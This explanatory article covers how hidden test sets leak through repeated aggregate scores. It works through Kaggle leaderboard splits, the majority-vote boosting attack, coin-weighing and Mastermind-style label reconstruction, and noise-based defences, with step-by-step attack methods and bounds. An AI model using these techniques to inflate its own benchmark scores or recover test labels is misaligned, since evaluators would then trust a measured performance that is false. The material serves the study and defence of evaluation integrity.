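# Reconstructing hidden test sets from repeated scores

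## What does a hidden test set hide, and what does a score reveal?

A hidden test set is a collection of n examples that an organiser uses to evaluate machine-learning models while keeping the answers, or the whole examples, from the people who built the models. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a correct answer, called a label, such as "cat". A participant submits either one list of predictions or one model, and the organiser returns an aggregate score, which is a single number computed over the whole set, without giving results for individual examples. The most common aggregate score is accuracy, the share of examples for which the prediction matches the label. Prediction contests, many benchmarks and some audits of commercial models work this way.

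Every score depends on the test set's hidden labels, so it reveals a little about them. One score reveals almost nothing useful, but someone who combines hundreds of scores may get an inflated result or recover the labels themselves.

### Why the model has to be independent of the test

Organisers usually want to use the n test items to learn how a model will do on fresh data of the same kind. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper on scoring rules for competitions, distinguishes a model's average error on the test items from its "true" error, the average expected on new items from the same source. If the modeller chose the model without any contact with the test items, the items are a random sample for that model, like the respondents in an opinion poll. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured accuracy then differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n).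 With n = 1,000, the score is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time.

Testing many models on the same items makes the scores only slightly less reliable, as long as all the models are fixed before any are scored. For k models the bound grows to 2k·exp(−2ε²n), because any of the k scores could be off by more than ε. With 1,000 items, testing a hundred models instead of one widens the margin from 4.3 points to 6.4, and testing ten thousand widens it only to 8.0.

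The calculation fails once submissions become adaptive, meaning that the submitter chooses them in light of earlier scores. In Blum and Hardt's formal model, each new classifier is a function of all the earlier classifiers and their scores. The hidden labels therefore influence, through the scores, which classifier is tested next, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes how easily this happens to a careful modeller. She does all her tuning on other data, tests one model on the untouched test set and reports an unbiased estimate. Then she has an idea for a better model and tests that too. Because she thought of the second model after seeing the first result, she no longer has a test set, strictly speaking. The book calls this problem adaptive overfitting. For a series of contests, it recommends keeping several test sets and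 turning each one into a tuning set after its round.

Statisticians know the same fault from ordinary data analysis. A researcher who looks at the data to pick promising variables, then runs a standard significance test on the same data, gets a p-value that doesn't account for the other analyses they might have run if the data had looked different. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) connects this with machine-learning competitions, where entrants keep checking the scoreboard much as an analyst keeps looking at the same data.

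The overfitting gap is the score on the reused test set minus the score expected on fresh data of the same kind, so a model that scores 84% on the test and 80% on fresh data has a gap of four points. In principle the gap can be arbitrarily large. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) proves that for every finite test on an unlimited range of inputs, a model that stores the test answers can get every test item right and everything else wrong. The paper's real-world example is Volkswagen, whose engineers knew the conditions of the official emissions test and designed diesel engines that ran cleanly under those conditions but not on the road.

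A submitter who sees only scores knows less about the test than Volkswagen's engineers, who knew it in full, but can still learn a good deal. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the error for k models chosen independently of an n-item test is on the order of √(log k / n), while a simple adaptive strategy can bias the score by as much as √(k/n). For 100 submissions and 1,000 items, ignoring constant factors, these are about 7 points and 32 points. The best-known strategy of this kind is the boosting attack, which combines many random submissions by majority vote.

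### Lists of predictions and whole models

A submitter's options depend heavily on what the organiser accepts as a submission. In the classic format of Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, participants download a training set with labels and a test set without them, then send back a list of labels, one for each test input. Blum and Hardt note that such a list does not specify how its author obtained the labels. An attacker therefore needs no model and can choose every label directly. They can submit random labels, or resubmit an earlier list with one label changed.

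Kaggle's main protection is to divide the test set in two. It uses one part to compute the public leaderboard scores shown during the contest, and the other for the final, private ranking. In its Photo Quality Prediction contest, for which Blum and Hardt had the submission files, 3,600 of the 12,000 test items were public and 8,400 private, and 200 teams made 1,785 submissions that Kaggle could process. Massaron and Banachewicz (2022) explain in *The Kaggle Book* that the division is usually random, or by date for time series, and that Kaggle releases all the test inputs together without marking which part each belongs to. Participants therefore predict labels for the whole set and receive a score for an unknown portion of it.

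This design protects the final ranking well. No score announced during the contest depends on the private labels, so nobody can learn about them from the scores, and the private part is still a fresh sample on the closing day. The public part has no such protection. Participants wrote many posts on Kaggle's forums about public scores that turned out higher than the final ones, and Kaggle responded mainly by limiting how often a team may submit and, to some extent, by rounding scores. However, it rounded them to five decimal places, and one item out of 3,600 changes the accuracy by 0.00028, so the exact number of correct answers was still visible. An organiser cannot keep using the private part in the same way, because it loses its protection once its scores are published and people begin to build on them.

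In the other format, participants submit a whole model. In Kaggle's code competitions, they submit a notebook, which is a file of runnable code, and Kaggle runs it on test data of which they have seen only a few examples. CodaLab, a platform for reproducible experiments, offers a small-scale version in which participants run their model on a public dataset and the organiser's script repeats the run with the hidden evaluation data instead. In a confidential audit, the auditor does not see the model either.

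Withholding the inputs prevents an attacker from directly changing individual predictions. An attacker who submits a list of predictions can change the one for item 17 and leave the rest alone, but one who submits a model has to guess how a change to the model will affect its predictions on inputs they haven't seen.

### What secure computation leaves open

An auditor and a model owner who do not trust each other can use secure two-party inference, a cryptographic protocol that runs one party's model on the other party's data. Such protocols often use secret sharing, which splits each number in the computation into two random-looking shares that add up to it. Each party holds one share and can learn nothing about the number from that share alone. *SecMoE* (2026), a protocol for models made up of many specialised "expert" parts, aims to reveal no more to either side than if a trusted third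 party had received both inputs, done the computation and returned the result. The model's architecture is public, including the type and size of each layer, but the weights (the numbers set by training) stay private. Under *OptiPrime* (2026), the party supplying the data learns only the prescribed output, and the security proof of *EncFormer* (2026) also rules out any leak beyond that output. All three assume that both parties follow the protocol, though either may try to infer what it can from the messages it receives.

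None of these guarantees limits what a party can work out from the output itself. If two colleagues use a perfectly secure protocol to compute their average salary, each can still find the other's salary by doubling the average and subtracting their own.

Buchsbaum and colleagues want to let a buyer test a seller's model without showing the seller the test or the buyer the model. They treat leakage during the test and leakage after it as separate problems. Secure computation deals with the first but not the second, because the parties still learn the result. A seller, or several sellers together, can collect pairs of models and scores and use them to learn about the test. A confidential audit that reports its result to the model owner can therefore leak information about the test much as a leaderboard does, however strong its encryption.

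### What there is to gain

A submitter who only wants a higher score does not need to know any label with certainty. If half the labels are yes and half are no, random guessing gets about 50% right. If the submitter has slight statistical evidence about each label, enough to make every guess right 55% of the time, expected accuracy rises to 55%, though the submitter still cannot tell which answers are correct.

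Label reconstruction is more ambitious because the submitter works out the correct labels from the scores alone. In a contest that accepts lists of predicted labels, the submitter can then submit the correct ones and get a perfect score. Reconstruction also does lasting harm to the test set, since anyone who has the labels can share them or train a model on them.

Item identification means working out which inputs the test set contains. If the organiser has published the inputs, the submitter only has to find out which of them count towards the public score. This is easy in a contest scored by exact accuracy on yes/no labels, because the submitter can test an item with one extra submission that changes only that item's prediction. If the public score does not change, the item is in the private part. If the score rises, the item is public and the new prediction is right. If it falls, the item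 is public and the old prediction was right.

When the inputs are secret, knowing that the label of item 17 is "yes" is no use without knowing what item 17 is. But a model owner who learns that a particular photograph is in the test can, without a leaked label, label it by hand and train on it.

### Counting the information in a score

A test with four yes/no labels is small enough to work through on paper. In this example, the hidden labels are 0100, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The submitter starts with 2⁴ = 16 possible answer keys and rules out any that do not fit the scores.

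| Submission | Accuracy | Answer keys still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 25% | 1000, 0100, 0010, 0001 |
| 1100 | 75% | 1000, 0100 |
| 1000 | 50% | 0100 |

The first score shows that there is one yes. The second shows that it is among the first two items, and the third shows which of the two it is. No submission so far has scored 100%, but the next one can. The procedure is adaptive, meaning that each submission can depend on earlier scores. If the second score had been 25%, the yes would have been among the last two items, and the third submission would have been 0010 instead of 1000. A low score is as useful as a high one. An accuracy of 0% would have revealed the entire key, since every correct answer would be the opposite of the one submitted.

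The same reasoning applies to a larger test, where information can be measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely, so 1,000 binary labels about which the submitter knows nothing contain 1,000 bits. An exact accuracy on 1,000 items takes one of 1,001 values, from 0 correct to 1,000 correct, so it carries at most log₂ 1,001 bits on average, or just under 10. A lucky submission could score 100% and reveal every label, but this is so rare that it hardly affects the average. The average is usually lower than this limit. If the labels are as unpredictable as coin flips, most submissions score close to 50%, and a score carries about 6 bits.

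No method can always recover all 1,000 labels from fewer than 101 accuracy scores. Each score has 1,001 possible values, so a hundred scores can form at most 1,001¹⁰⁰ different sequences. This is less than the number of possible answer keys, which is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1,024¹⁰⁰. At least two answer keys must therefore produce the same hundred scores, and the submitter cannot tell them apart. Choosing submissions adaptively does not help, because each new submission depends only on the scores before it.

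The floor does not show that 101 scores are enough. On the four-item test, the same counting argument rules out a single score, because it has only five possible values and there are 16 possible keys. The argument does not rule out two scores, but every strategy needs a fourth score for some keys, and which keys those are depends on the submissions. For instance, if the first submission is 1111 and it scores 50%, six keys remain, and no two further submissions can always tell them apart.

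Coarser scores raise the minimum number of submissions needed to reconstruct the test set, but by less than one might expect. Blum and Hardt observe that a score exact to one item reveals about log n bits, and that a score accurate only to within 1/√n reveals the same amount up to a constant factor. For 1,000 items, rounding accuracy to the nearest 1/√n, or about 3.2 percentage points, leaves 33 possible values. Each score then carries at most about 5 bits instead of 10, and the minimum rises from 101 submissions to 199.

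## How can random guesses climb a leaderboard?

On a test with yes/no labels, a participant can use the boosting attack to reach a high public score without training a model or even opening the data.

### The attack step by step

The attacker writes k lists of predictions by flipping a fair coin for every test item, then submits each list and notes its accuracy. Most lists score slightly above or below 50%. In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker discards every list that scored below 50%. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, keeps those lists but reverses all their predictions, because reversing a list that is right on 48% of yes/no items makes it right on 52%. In both versions, the attacker then takes the majority prediction for each item across the resulting lists and submits these predictions as one last list.

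Here is the attack with three random lists on six items, whose hidden labels are 011010.

| List submitted | Correct | List used in the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 101010 | 4 of 6 | 101010 |
| 111101 | 2 of 6 | 000010 (reversed) |
| 011100 | 4 of 6 | 011100 |
| 001010 (the majority vote) | 5 of 6 | |

Each of the three lists in the vote is wrong on two items, but mostly on different ones, so two correct lists usually outvote the mistaken one. The vote is wrong only on the second item, where two lists are wrong. Three random lists will rarely have so little overlap in their errors, but with hundreds of lists, voting reliably improves accuracy.

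The name comes from boosting, a family of machine-learning methods that combine many weak predictors into an accurate one. Zheng notes that the attack is not really a boosting technique. A boosting algorithm gives extra weight to the items that earlier predictors got wrong. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) points out that an attacker cannot reweight the items of a hidden test set. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) uses the plainer name "majority attack".

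### Why the vote works

A random list gets half of the n items right on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2 items. Its accuracy therefore tends to differ from 1/2 by about 1/(2√n), which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 items. Once the attacker has reversed the lists that fell short, every list is above 1/2 by the size of its deviation. The average size of a normally distributed deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The average list in the vote is therefore right on a share of the items equal to

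1/2 + 0.8 × 1/(2√n) = 1/2 + 0.4/√n.

For 1,000 items this is 51.3%, which is hardly better than guessing.

Now take a single item. Each of the k lists is right about it with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n, independently of the others. On average, the number of correct votes exceeds half of k by 0.4k/√n, while chance makes the count vary with a standard deviation of about √k/2. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives 0.8·√(k/n). The majority is therefore right with probability of about

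Φ(0.8·√(k/n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. More lists help because the lead of the correct label grows in proportion to k and the random variation only in proportion to √k.

Zheng's simulation agrees with this formula. On a test of 1,000 random labels, the attacker's score climbed from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions, and the formula gives Φ(0.8) = 0.79. When k is much smaller than n, the formula simplifies to a gain of about 0.32·√(k/n), so doubling the gain takes four times as many submissions. Blum and Hardt's version discards the lists that scored below 50%, which are about half of them, so with 1,000 submissions it does about as well as Zheng's does with 500, and would reach 71% on the same test.

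Blum and Hardt prove that their version of the attack gains on the order of √(k/n) with probability 2/3, even if every announced score is off by as much as 1/√n. So rounding scores to five decimal places, as Kaggle did, would not stop the attack on any test with fewer than ten billion items.

### Voting against picking the best

A simpler method is to submit k random lists and keep the one with the highest score. The best of k random lists scores about √(2 ln k) standard deviations above average, a gain of roughly √(ln k/(2n)). Both methods use the same submissions, but this one ignores the information in the other k − 1 scores. The expected scores on a test of 1,000 yes/no items are as follows.

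| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 99% |

To double the gain from picking the best of k submissions, the attacker has to raise k to roughly its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Organisers cannot rule out an error of this size, because Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring rule can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(log k / n), even when the participants fix all their submissions in advance.

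The majority vote is the only adaptive step in the boosting attack. The attacker could write all k random lists before the contest opens, and their scores would be fair because each list is expected to get 50% on fresh data and scores close to 50% on the test. A single submission that uses those scores is then enough to produce a gap of almost 30 points between its test score and its expected accuracy on fresh data.

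An attacker with enough submissions can do better than voting by starting from one random list and changing a single prediction at a time, learning one label from each score. About half of the predictions checked are wrong, so k submissions gain about k/2 correct items. On a 1,000-item test, 100 submissions add 5 points this way, compared with 10 for voting. About 1,000 submissions reveal every label, while voting reaches 79% accuracy. The two methods perform equally well when k is a little under 0.4n, so voting is more useful to an attacker with few submissions relative to the size of the test.

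### Why the other labels are unaffected

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The attacker submitted predictions for all 12,000 items without knowing which ones were public. As the number of submissions grew, the majority vote's public score, averaged over five runs, rose well above its accuracy on the other 8,000 items, which stayed close to 50%. The calculation above gives a public score of about 61% for 1,000 submissions.

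The attacker keeps or discards each list based on its public score, which depends only on the public labels. The kept lists are therefore more likely than chance to have the right label for a public item. Their predictions for private items are still fair coin flips, so a majority vote on a private item is as likely to be wrong as right. This means the whole improvement in the public score is overfitting gap.

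The same thing happens when the attacker submits predictors that can be run on new examples. In a simulation in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026), each example has a random yes/no label and 4,095 coin flips, which serve as the outputs of 4,095 random predictors. The attack takes a majority vote of predictors that happened to do well on a reused sample of 2,000 examples. The vote beats chance on that sample but not on fresh data.

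### Making the attack stronger

A plain majority vote counts a list that scored 54% the same as one that scored 50.1%. Feldman and colleagues instead weight the votes by each list's accuracy. For each item and each possible label, their attacker multiplies the accuracies of the lists that predicted the label by the error rates of the lists that did not, then chooses the label with the largest product. They prove that no other rule does better when the lists are purely random and the attacker works out each item's label separately. On yes/no labels, the calculation above then gives a score of Φ(√(k/n)) instead of Φ(0.8·√(k/n)), which is 84% rather than 79% for 1,000 submissions on 1,000 items. Weighting also lets the attacker reach any given score with about a third fewer submissions.

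A score of 84% is still useless on a leaderboard where legitimate models get 95%, but the attacker can start from real models instead of coin flips. A random list of yes/no predictions is a random mixture of two lists, one that always predicts yes and one that always predicts no. The attacker can replace these lists with the predictions of two models. They build each mixture by choosing at random which model to follow for each item, and they keep the mixtures that score above the two models' average score.

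Only the items on which the models disagree now matter. Suppose two models each get 80% of 4,000 items right and disagree on 400, with each model right on half of those. The attack then works as if the test had 400 items. After 400 submissions, the vote is right on about 315 of the disputed items instead of 200, and the overall score rises from 80% to almost 83%. Coin flips over the whole test would reach only 60% with the same number of submissions.

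*The Leaderboard Problem*, a notebook of runnable code, applies this version to the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest that ran from 2011 to 2013. The contest measured prediction error, so lower scores were better. In the simulation, 700 submissions lowered the error from 0.462 to 0.452, which would have raised the entry from about 146th to sixth on the public leaderboard. One team in the real contest made 671 submissions, so 700 is plausible.

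The ranks deserve less trust. The real labels were not available, so the code uses invented labels chosen to fit the published scores of two simple benchmarks. It also mistakenly enters one benchmark score, 0.522, where the calculation needs its square, 0.273, which makes the invented hospital stays rarer and longer than the published scores imply. More importantly, the code creates the two starting solutions by adding independent random errors to the invented labels. Real models tend to fail on the same items, as Blum and Hardt found among the best entries in Kaggle's photo contest, and according to the notebook, two similar solutions leave little to gain.

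### More than two classes

Many tests have more than two possible labels. ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, has 1,000. If there are m equally likely labels, a random guess is right with probability 1/m, and the scores of random lists vary less as m grows. On 50,000 items, the number of correct guesses has a standard deviation of 112 when m = 2, but only about 7 when m = 1,000, so an attacker gains less from selecting lists that score well by chance.

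Feldman and colleagues prove a limit on what any attack can achieve when the attacker knows nothing about the labels beforehand. Leaving out logarithmic factors, k scores cannot raise the accuracy above 1/m by more than the order of

max(√(k/(mn)), k/n).

The proof counts possible score sequences, much like the argument that 1,000 labels cannot always be recovered from fewer than 101 scores. If someone fixes a list before the labels are drawn at random, the chance that it beats 1/m by at least ε is at most exp(−mnε²/(2 + mε)). The attacker's final list depends only on the k scores, which can form at most (n + 1)^k different sequences, so the chance that the attack succeeds is at most (n + 1)^k times that bound. This product is tiny unless mnε²/(2 + mε) is at most about k·ln(n + 1). Solving for ε gives the limit's square-root term when mε is small and its k/n term when mε is large.

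Where the square-root term is larger, an attacker on a test with m possible labels needs at least m/2 times as many submissions as on a yes/no test before the bound allows the same gain. Feldman and colleagues find this surprising because writing down one of m labels takes only log₂ m bits, about 10 when m = 1,000.

They could guarantee their own weighted vote a gain of only √(k/(m²n)), which is smaller than this limit by a factor of √m. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) asked in *Open Problem* how many scores an attacker needs. Acharya and Suresh (2019) answered in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* with efficient attacks that match the limit up to logarithmic factors.

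When k is small, their attacker ignores all but two of the labels, say "cat" and "dog", and divides the items into k − 1 blocks. The first submission predicts "dog" everywhere. Each later submission switches one more block to "cat". The score rises if that block contains more cats than dogs and falls if it contains more dogs. In the final list, the attacker gives every item the more common of the two labels in its block.

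A block has about n/k items, including about n/(km) cats and as many dogs, and each of these two counts varies by about √(n/(km)). Choosing the more common label gains roughly √(n/(km)) correct predictions per block. Over k blocks, the gain is roughly √(kn/m) correct predictions, or a share √(k/(mn)) of the test. On a yes/no test with as many blocks as items, the procedure is the same as changing one prediction at a time.

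For larger k, Acharya and Suresh's attacker concentrates on about k/(9 ln m) items and predicts the same label for all the others. Across the k submissions, each chosen item receives every possible label equally often. The attacker then averages the scores of the submissions that gave an item the label "cat", does the same for every other label, and picks the label with the highest average. This is right with probability of at least 3/4 for each chosen item, so the gain is of order k/n: roughly one item per submission, apart from the logarithm. The two rates are equal at k = n/m. (A summary table in the paper prints this threshold upside down, as m/n.)

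For n = 50,000 and k = 1,000, the orders of magnitude are:

| | m = 2 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of random guessing | 50% | 0.1% |
| Threshold n/m | 25,000 | 50 |
| √(k/(mn)) | 10 points | 0.4 points |
| k/n | 2 points | 2 points |
| Order of the largest possible gain | 10 points | 2 points |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which change them considerably. For m = 2, the majority vote would gain about 4.5 points and the weighted vote about 5.6, rather than 10. For m = 1,000, the 2 points are only the order of the upper limit, and neither of Acharya and Suresh's guarantees applies. At this size, the guarantee for the block method holds for at most 26 submissions, and the guarantee for the other method requires more than 62,000. An attacker who used the block method anyway, with about 1,000 blocks of 50 items, would gain about 48 items, or 0.1 points. The proven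 limit is also loose. With its constants and logarithms included, it is 43 points for m = 1,000 and 66 points for m = 2, where the largest possible gain is 50.

An attacker who already has a good model faces a much easier problem. Feldman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, starting from a standard model that labelled 75.1% of them correctly. When they used the model's confidence in each label as the starting point for the weighted vote, 5,200 submissions added only 0.42 percentage points. The gain rose to 1.44 points when they restricted the attack to the 10,000 images where the model's confidence was lowest. They then also limited the choice for each image to the model's top two labels. Together, these restrictions turned a test with 50,000 images and 1,000 classes into something close to a yes/no test with 10,000 images, and the gain rose to 3.0 points. That is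 about 1,500 images, or one for every three or four submissions.

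## How many accuracy scores recover every label?

Recovering every label from accuracy scores is the same puzzle as a simplified form of the board game Mastermind. One player hides a row of coloured pegs, the other guesses the row, and after each guess the first player says how many positions match. With two colours, the hidden row is a list of n yes/no labels, each guess is a submission, and the number of matches is the accuracy multiplied by n. Martinsson and Su (2020), in *Mastermind with a Linear Number of Queries*, trace the puzzle to a question that Shapiro and Fine posed in 1960: if some of n coins are counterfeit and weigh a gram less than the rest, how few weighings on a spring scale that shows exact total weight will find all the counterfeits?

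### Overlapping groups

Changing one prediction at a time, as in the previous section, recovers all n labels in about n submissions. Erdős and Rényi noted in *On Two Problems of Information Theory* (1963) that exactly n are enough. If the first submission predicts "yes" for every item, its score gives the number of yes labels, so the last label can be worked out from the others. For up to four items, no set of submissions written in advance can recover every label with fewer.

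Testing items in groups can save a submission once there are five items. Suppose the submitter predicts "no" everywhere, then switches three items to "yes". Each yes label among the three adds one correct prediction and each no label removes one, so a change of +1 in the number of correct predictions means two yes labels and one no. In general, a group of g items contains (g + change)/2 yes labels. Once the submitter knows the score of the all-"no" list, an accuracy score is therefore as useful as a weighing.

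Erdős and Rényi find which of four coins are false in three weighings, first weighing coins 1, 2 and 3 together, then 1, 3 and 4, then 1, 2 and 4. The example below uses the same groups on a five-item test whose hidden labels are 01101.

| Submission | Correct | Change from first score | Yes labels in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 2 of 5 | | |
| 11100 | 3 of 5 | +1 | 2 among items 1, 2, 3 |
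| 10110 | 1 of 5 | −1 | 1 among items 1, 3, 4 |
| 11010 | 1 of 5 | −1 | 1 among items 1, 2, 4 |

The three group counts add up to 4. This sum counts item 1 three times and items 2, 3 and 4 twice each, so it would be an odd number if item 1 were a yes. Item 1 is therefore a no, and items 2, 3 and 4 contain 4/2 = 2 yes labels. The first group leaves out item 4 but contains both yes labels, so items 2 and 3 are yes and item 4 is a no. The first score showed three yes labels in total, so item 5 is also a yes. The four scores give all five labels, and the submitter could have written all four lists in advance.

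Cutting a longer test into groups of four takes three submissions per group plus the all-"no" list, or 751 for 1,000 items.

### Larger savings

The saving comes from using one number twice, first for whether it is odd or even and then for its size. Cantor and Mills found a way to repeat this trick, which Martinsson and Su describe. Suppose a scheme finds the false coins in a pile of c coins with w readings. Take two such piles and w extra coins. For each reading in the scheme, make two new ones:

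- the results for the two piles added together, plus one extra coin;
- the result for the first pile minus the result for the second.

The sum of the two readings is twice the first pile's result plus the extra coin, so it is odd exactly when the extra coin is false. Once that coin is known, the results for both piles follow. If the original scheme handles c coins with w readings, the new one handles 2c + w coins with 2w readings, so the w extra coins need no additional readings. Repeating this step from one coin and one reading gives schemes that find the false coins among 3 coins with 2 readings, 8 with 4, 20 with 8 and, eventually, 1,280 with 256.

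Finding the difference between two piles takes two ordinary weighings, but Cantor and Mills used a more careful analysis to reduce the total number of ordinary weighings to about 2n/log₂ n. Lindström independently reached the same number. For n = 1,000 yes/no labels, that is about 200 weighings.

The formula describes very large n, so an explicit construction is a better guide to a real test. *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale* (Bshouty, 2009) gives one that uses 256 weighings for 1,024 coins. One weighing includes every coin and corresponds to the all-"yes" list, so an attacker needs no extra submission to convert scores into counts. A test with 1,000 labels therefore takes at most 256 submissions.

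Decoding is quick. The attacker adds and subtracts the 256 counts in the pattern of a Fourier transform to get 256 new numbers, each belonging to a separate group of at most eight items. The number for the largest group is a sum in which a yes on the first item adds 1/2, a yes on the second adds 1/4, a yes on the third adds 1/8, and so on. The binary digits of this sum are therefore that group's labels. The attacker then subtracts the group's contribution from the other numbers and moves on to the next largest groups.

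Acharya and Suresh credit Bshouty with an efficient algorithm for yes/no labels, but Bshouty notes that the constructions from the 1960s already allowed efficient decoding. His main advance is an efficient adaptive method for n coins of which a known number d are false. Its leading term is 2d·log₂(n/d)/log₂ d weighings. The method is useful for tests with few positives, such as fraud or rare diseases. With 100 yes labels among 10,000 items, the leading term is 200 weighings, compared with about 1,500 from 2n/log₂ n. The method repeatedly halves groups of items, drops the halves with no yes labels, and uses overlapping weighings to count the yes labels in many halves at once.

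### Where the factor of two comes from

For 1,000 labels, the formula 2n/log₂ n gives about twice as many submissions as the minimum of 101 given by the simplest bit count. Martinsson (2022), in *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback*, attributes the difference to the distribution of scores. If the labels are random coin flips, any list of guesses fixed in advance gets about n/2 right, give or take a multiple of √n. Its score effectively takes one of about √n values instead of n + 1, so it provides about log₂ √n bits, which is half of log₂ n.

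Erdős and Rényi proved that lists written in advance need at least 2n/log₂ n submissions, apart from terms that become relatively small as n grows. Those terms still matter at n = 1,000, where a score carries 6.03 bits and half of log₂ n is 5, so this argument gives a minimum of 166 submissions rather than 200.

Random lists do nearly as well as carefully designed ones. Take a wrong answer key that differs from the true one on d items. A random list scores the same against both keys only if it agrees with the true key on exactly half of those d items, which happens with probability about 0.8/√d. Most wrong keys differ from the true one on about half the items, so with n = 1,000 items, a random list fails to rule out such a key about 3.6% of the time. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys, and about 215 random lists will almost certainly rule out every wrong one. Erdős and Rényi also asked for one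 set of random lists that works for every possible answer key, which takes about 3.17n/log₂ n lists, or 318 for n = 1,000.

| Method or limit for 1,000 yes/no labels | Submissions |
|---|---|
| One prediction changed at a time | 1,000 |
| Groups of four | 751 |
| Bshouty's construction | 256 |
| Random lists, with unlimited computing | about 215 |
| Minimum for lists written in advance | 166 |
| Minimum for adaptive lists, from the simple bit count | 101 |

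The boosting attack from the previous section therefore leaves most of the information in the scores unused. After 215 random lists, only one key fits the scores, yet the majority vote gets about 64% of the labels right. Finding that key is hard because trying all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible keys is impossible. Martinsson and Su cite a proof by Viglietta that, with two possible labels, even deciding whether any key fits a set of guesses and scores is NP-hard. This means no known method is fast on every instance. Designed lists avoid the problem because their structure makes decoding easy.

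An attacker with more submissions can solve linear equations instead. Each exact score gives one equation in the n unknown labels. When n = 1,000, the scores of 1,000 random lists almost certainly give 1,000 independent equations. Solving them recovers every label, whereas the majority vote gets 79% right from the same scores.

No one knows whether adaptive submissions can beat 2n/log₂ n. Once the submitter has learned something about the labels, the scores of later lists need not cluster around n/2, so each score might provide more bits of information. When Martinsson described the gap between n/log₂(n + 1) and 2n/log₂ n as an important open question, nobody had shown how to exploit this for yes/no labels.

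### Mastermind with more colours

An answer key for n items with m possible labels contains n·log₂ m bits, so the bit count gives a minimum of n·log₂ m/log₂(n + 1) submissions. Chvátal showed in 1983 that random submissions come within a constant factor of this minimum as long as m is well below n (at most n raised to some power less than 1). Martinsson reports that, for a fixed number of labels, Jiang and Polyanskii later found the smallest possible number of submissions when all are written in advance, which is about 2n·log₂ m/log₂ n. On a test with ten labels and 10,000 items, that is about 5,000 submissions, compared with a minimum of 2,500 from the bit count and about 45,000 for trying labels one item at a time.

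Choosing each list based on earlier scores becomes valuable when there are many possible labels. On a test the size of ImageNet's, with 50,000 images and 1,000 classes, a list written in advance gets about 50 items right, give or take 7, if the labels are random. Its score carries less than 5 bits, so recovering every label would take more than 100,000 such lists. If each list can depend on earlier scores, counting bits rules out only totals below about 32,000.

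When m = n, a random list gets about one item right, and its score gives only a bit or two of information. Martinsson and Su call this a bootstrapping paradox, because the submitter needs informative scores to design lists that produce informative scores. They still recover every label with a number of adaptive submissions proportional to n, whereas lists written in advance need on the order of n·log n. Martinsson then proved that, in the general case, an adaptive submitter needs n·log m/log n + m scores, up to constant factors. The m term is needed because a submitter who has never got a particular item right cannot distinguish between the labels they have not yet tried on it.

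### Scores that contain errors

An organiser cannot do much to prevent reconstruction by occasionally reporting wrong scores. In *Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problems with the Presence of Noise*, Bshouty and Mazzawi use error-correcting codes to design weighings that recover every coin even when some results are missing or completely wrong. Their method still takes on the order of n/log n weighings, and it tolerates up to n^c bad results for any fixed c below 1.

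An organiser can also add a small error to every score. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, studied this for a database that holds one secret bit per person and answers questions of the form "how many people in this group have a 1?". Hidden yes/no labels form such a database. If every accuracy score is off by at most E items, the group counts an attacker derives from the scores are also off by at most E.

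In their first result, the attacker asks about every possible group, then picks any answer key whose counts are all within E of the announced ones. At least one such key exists, since the true key qualifies. The chosen key is wrong on at most 4E items. If it were wrong on more, then more than 2E of its errors would be of one kind, say items it marks "yes" whose true label is "no". On the group of exactly those items, its count would differ from the true count by more than 2E. That is impossible, because both counts are within E of the same announced number, so they differ by at most 2E.

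If an organiser rounds accuracy on 1,000 items to whole percentage points, each score is off by at most 5 items, so the attacker would get at least 980 labels right. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions*, point out that recovering most of the labels is a weaker goal than recovering all of them. They recover all the labels from a single score for several metrics other than accuracy.

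Asking about every group takes 2ⁿ questions, so the first attack is impractical. Dinur and Nissim's second result gives a practical attack for errors well below √n. It recovers nearly all the labels from about n·(log n)² random groups, with a manageable amount of computation. The attacker treats each label as an unknown number between 0 and 1, uses linear programming (a standard method for satisfying many linear constraints at once) to find values that fit every announced count to within E, and rounds each value to 0 or 1.

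To see why √n is the threshold, suppose a candidate key is wrong on a fixed share of the items, say a tenth. On a random group, its wrong yeses and wrong noes partly cancel, but its count still typically differs from the true one by something on the order of √n. If the errors in the reported counts are much smaller than that, each random group has a fair chance of ruling out the candidate. Enough groups will rule out every candidate with that many wrong labels.

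An error of √n items changes accuracy by 1/√n, or 3.2 percentage points on a 1,000-item test. Random selection of the test items already gives accuracy a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points. An organiser who keeps the added errors well below this sampling noise, so that the scores stay as informative as before, leaves the labels exposed to someone with enough submissions. Dwork and Nissim write in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that protecting a database requires either keeping the number of questions well below the number of records or adding so much noise that the database becomes almost useless.

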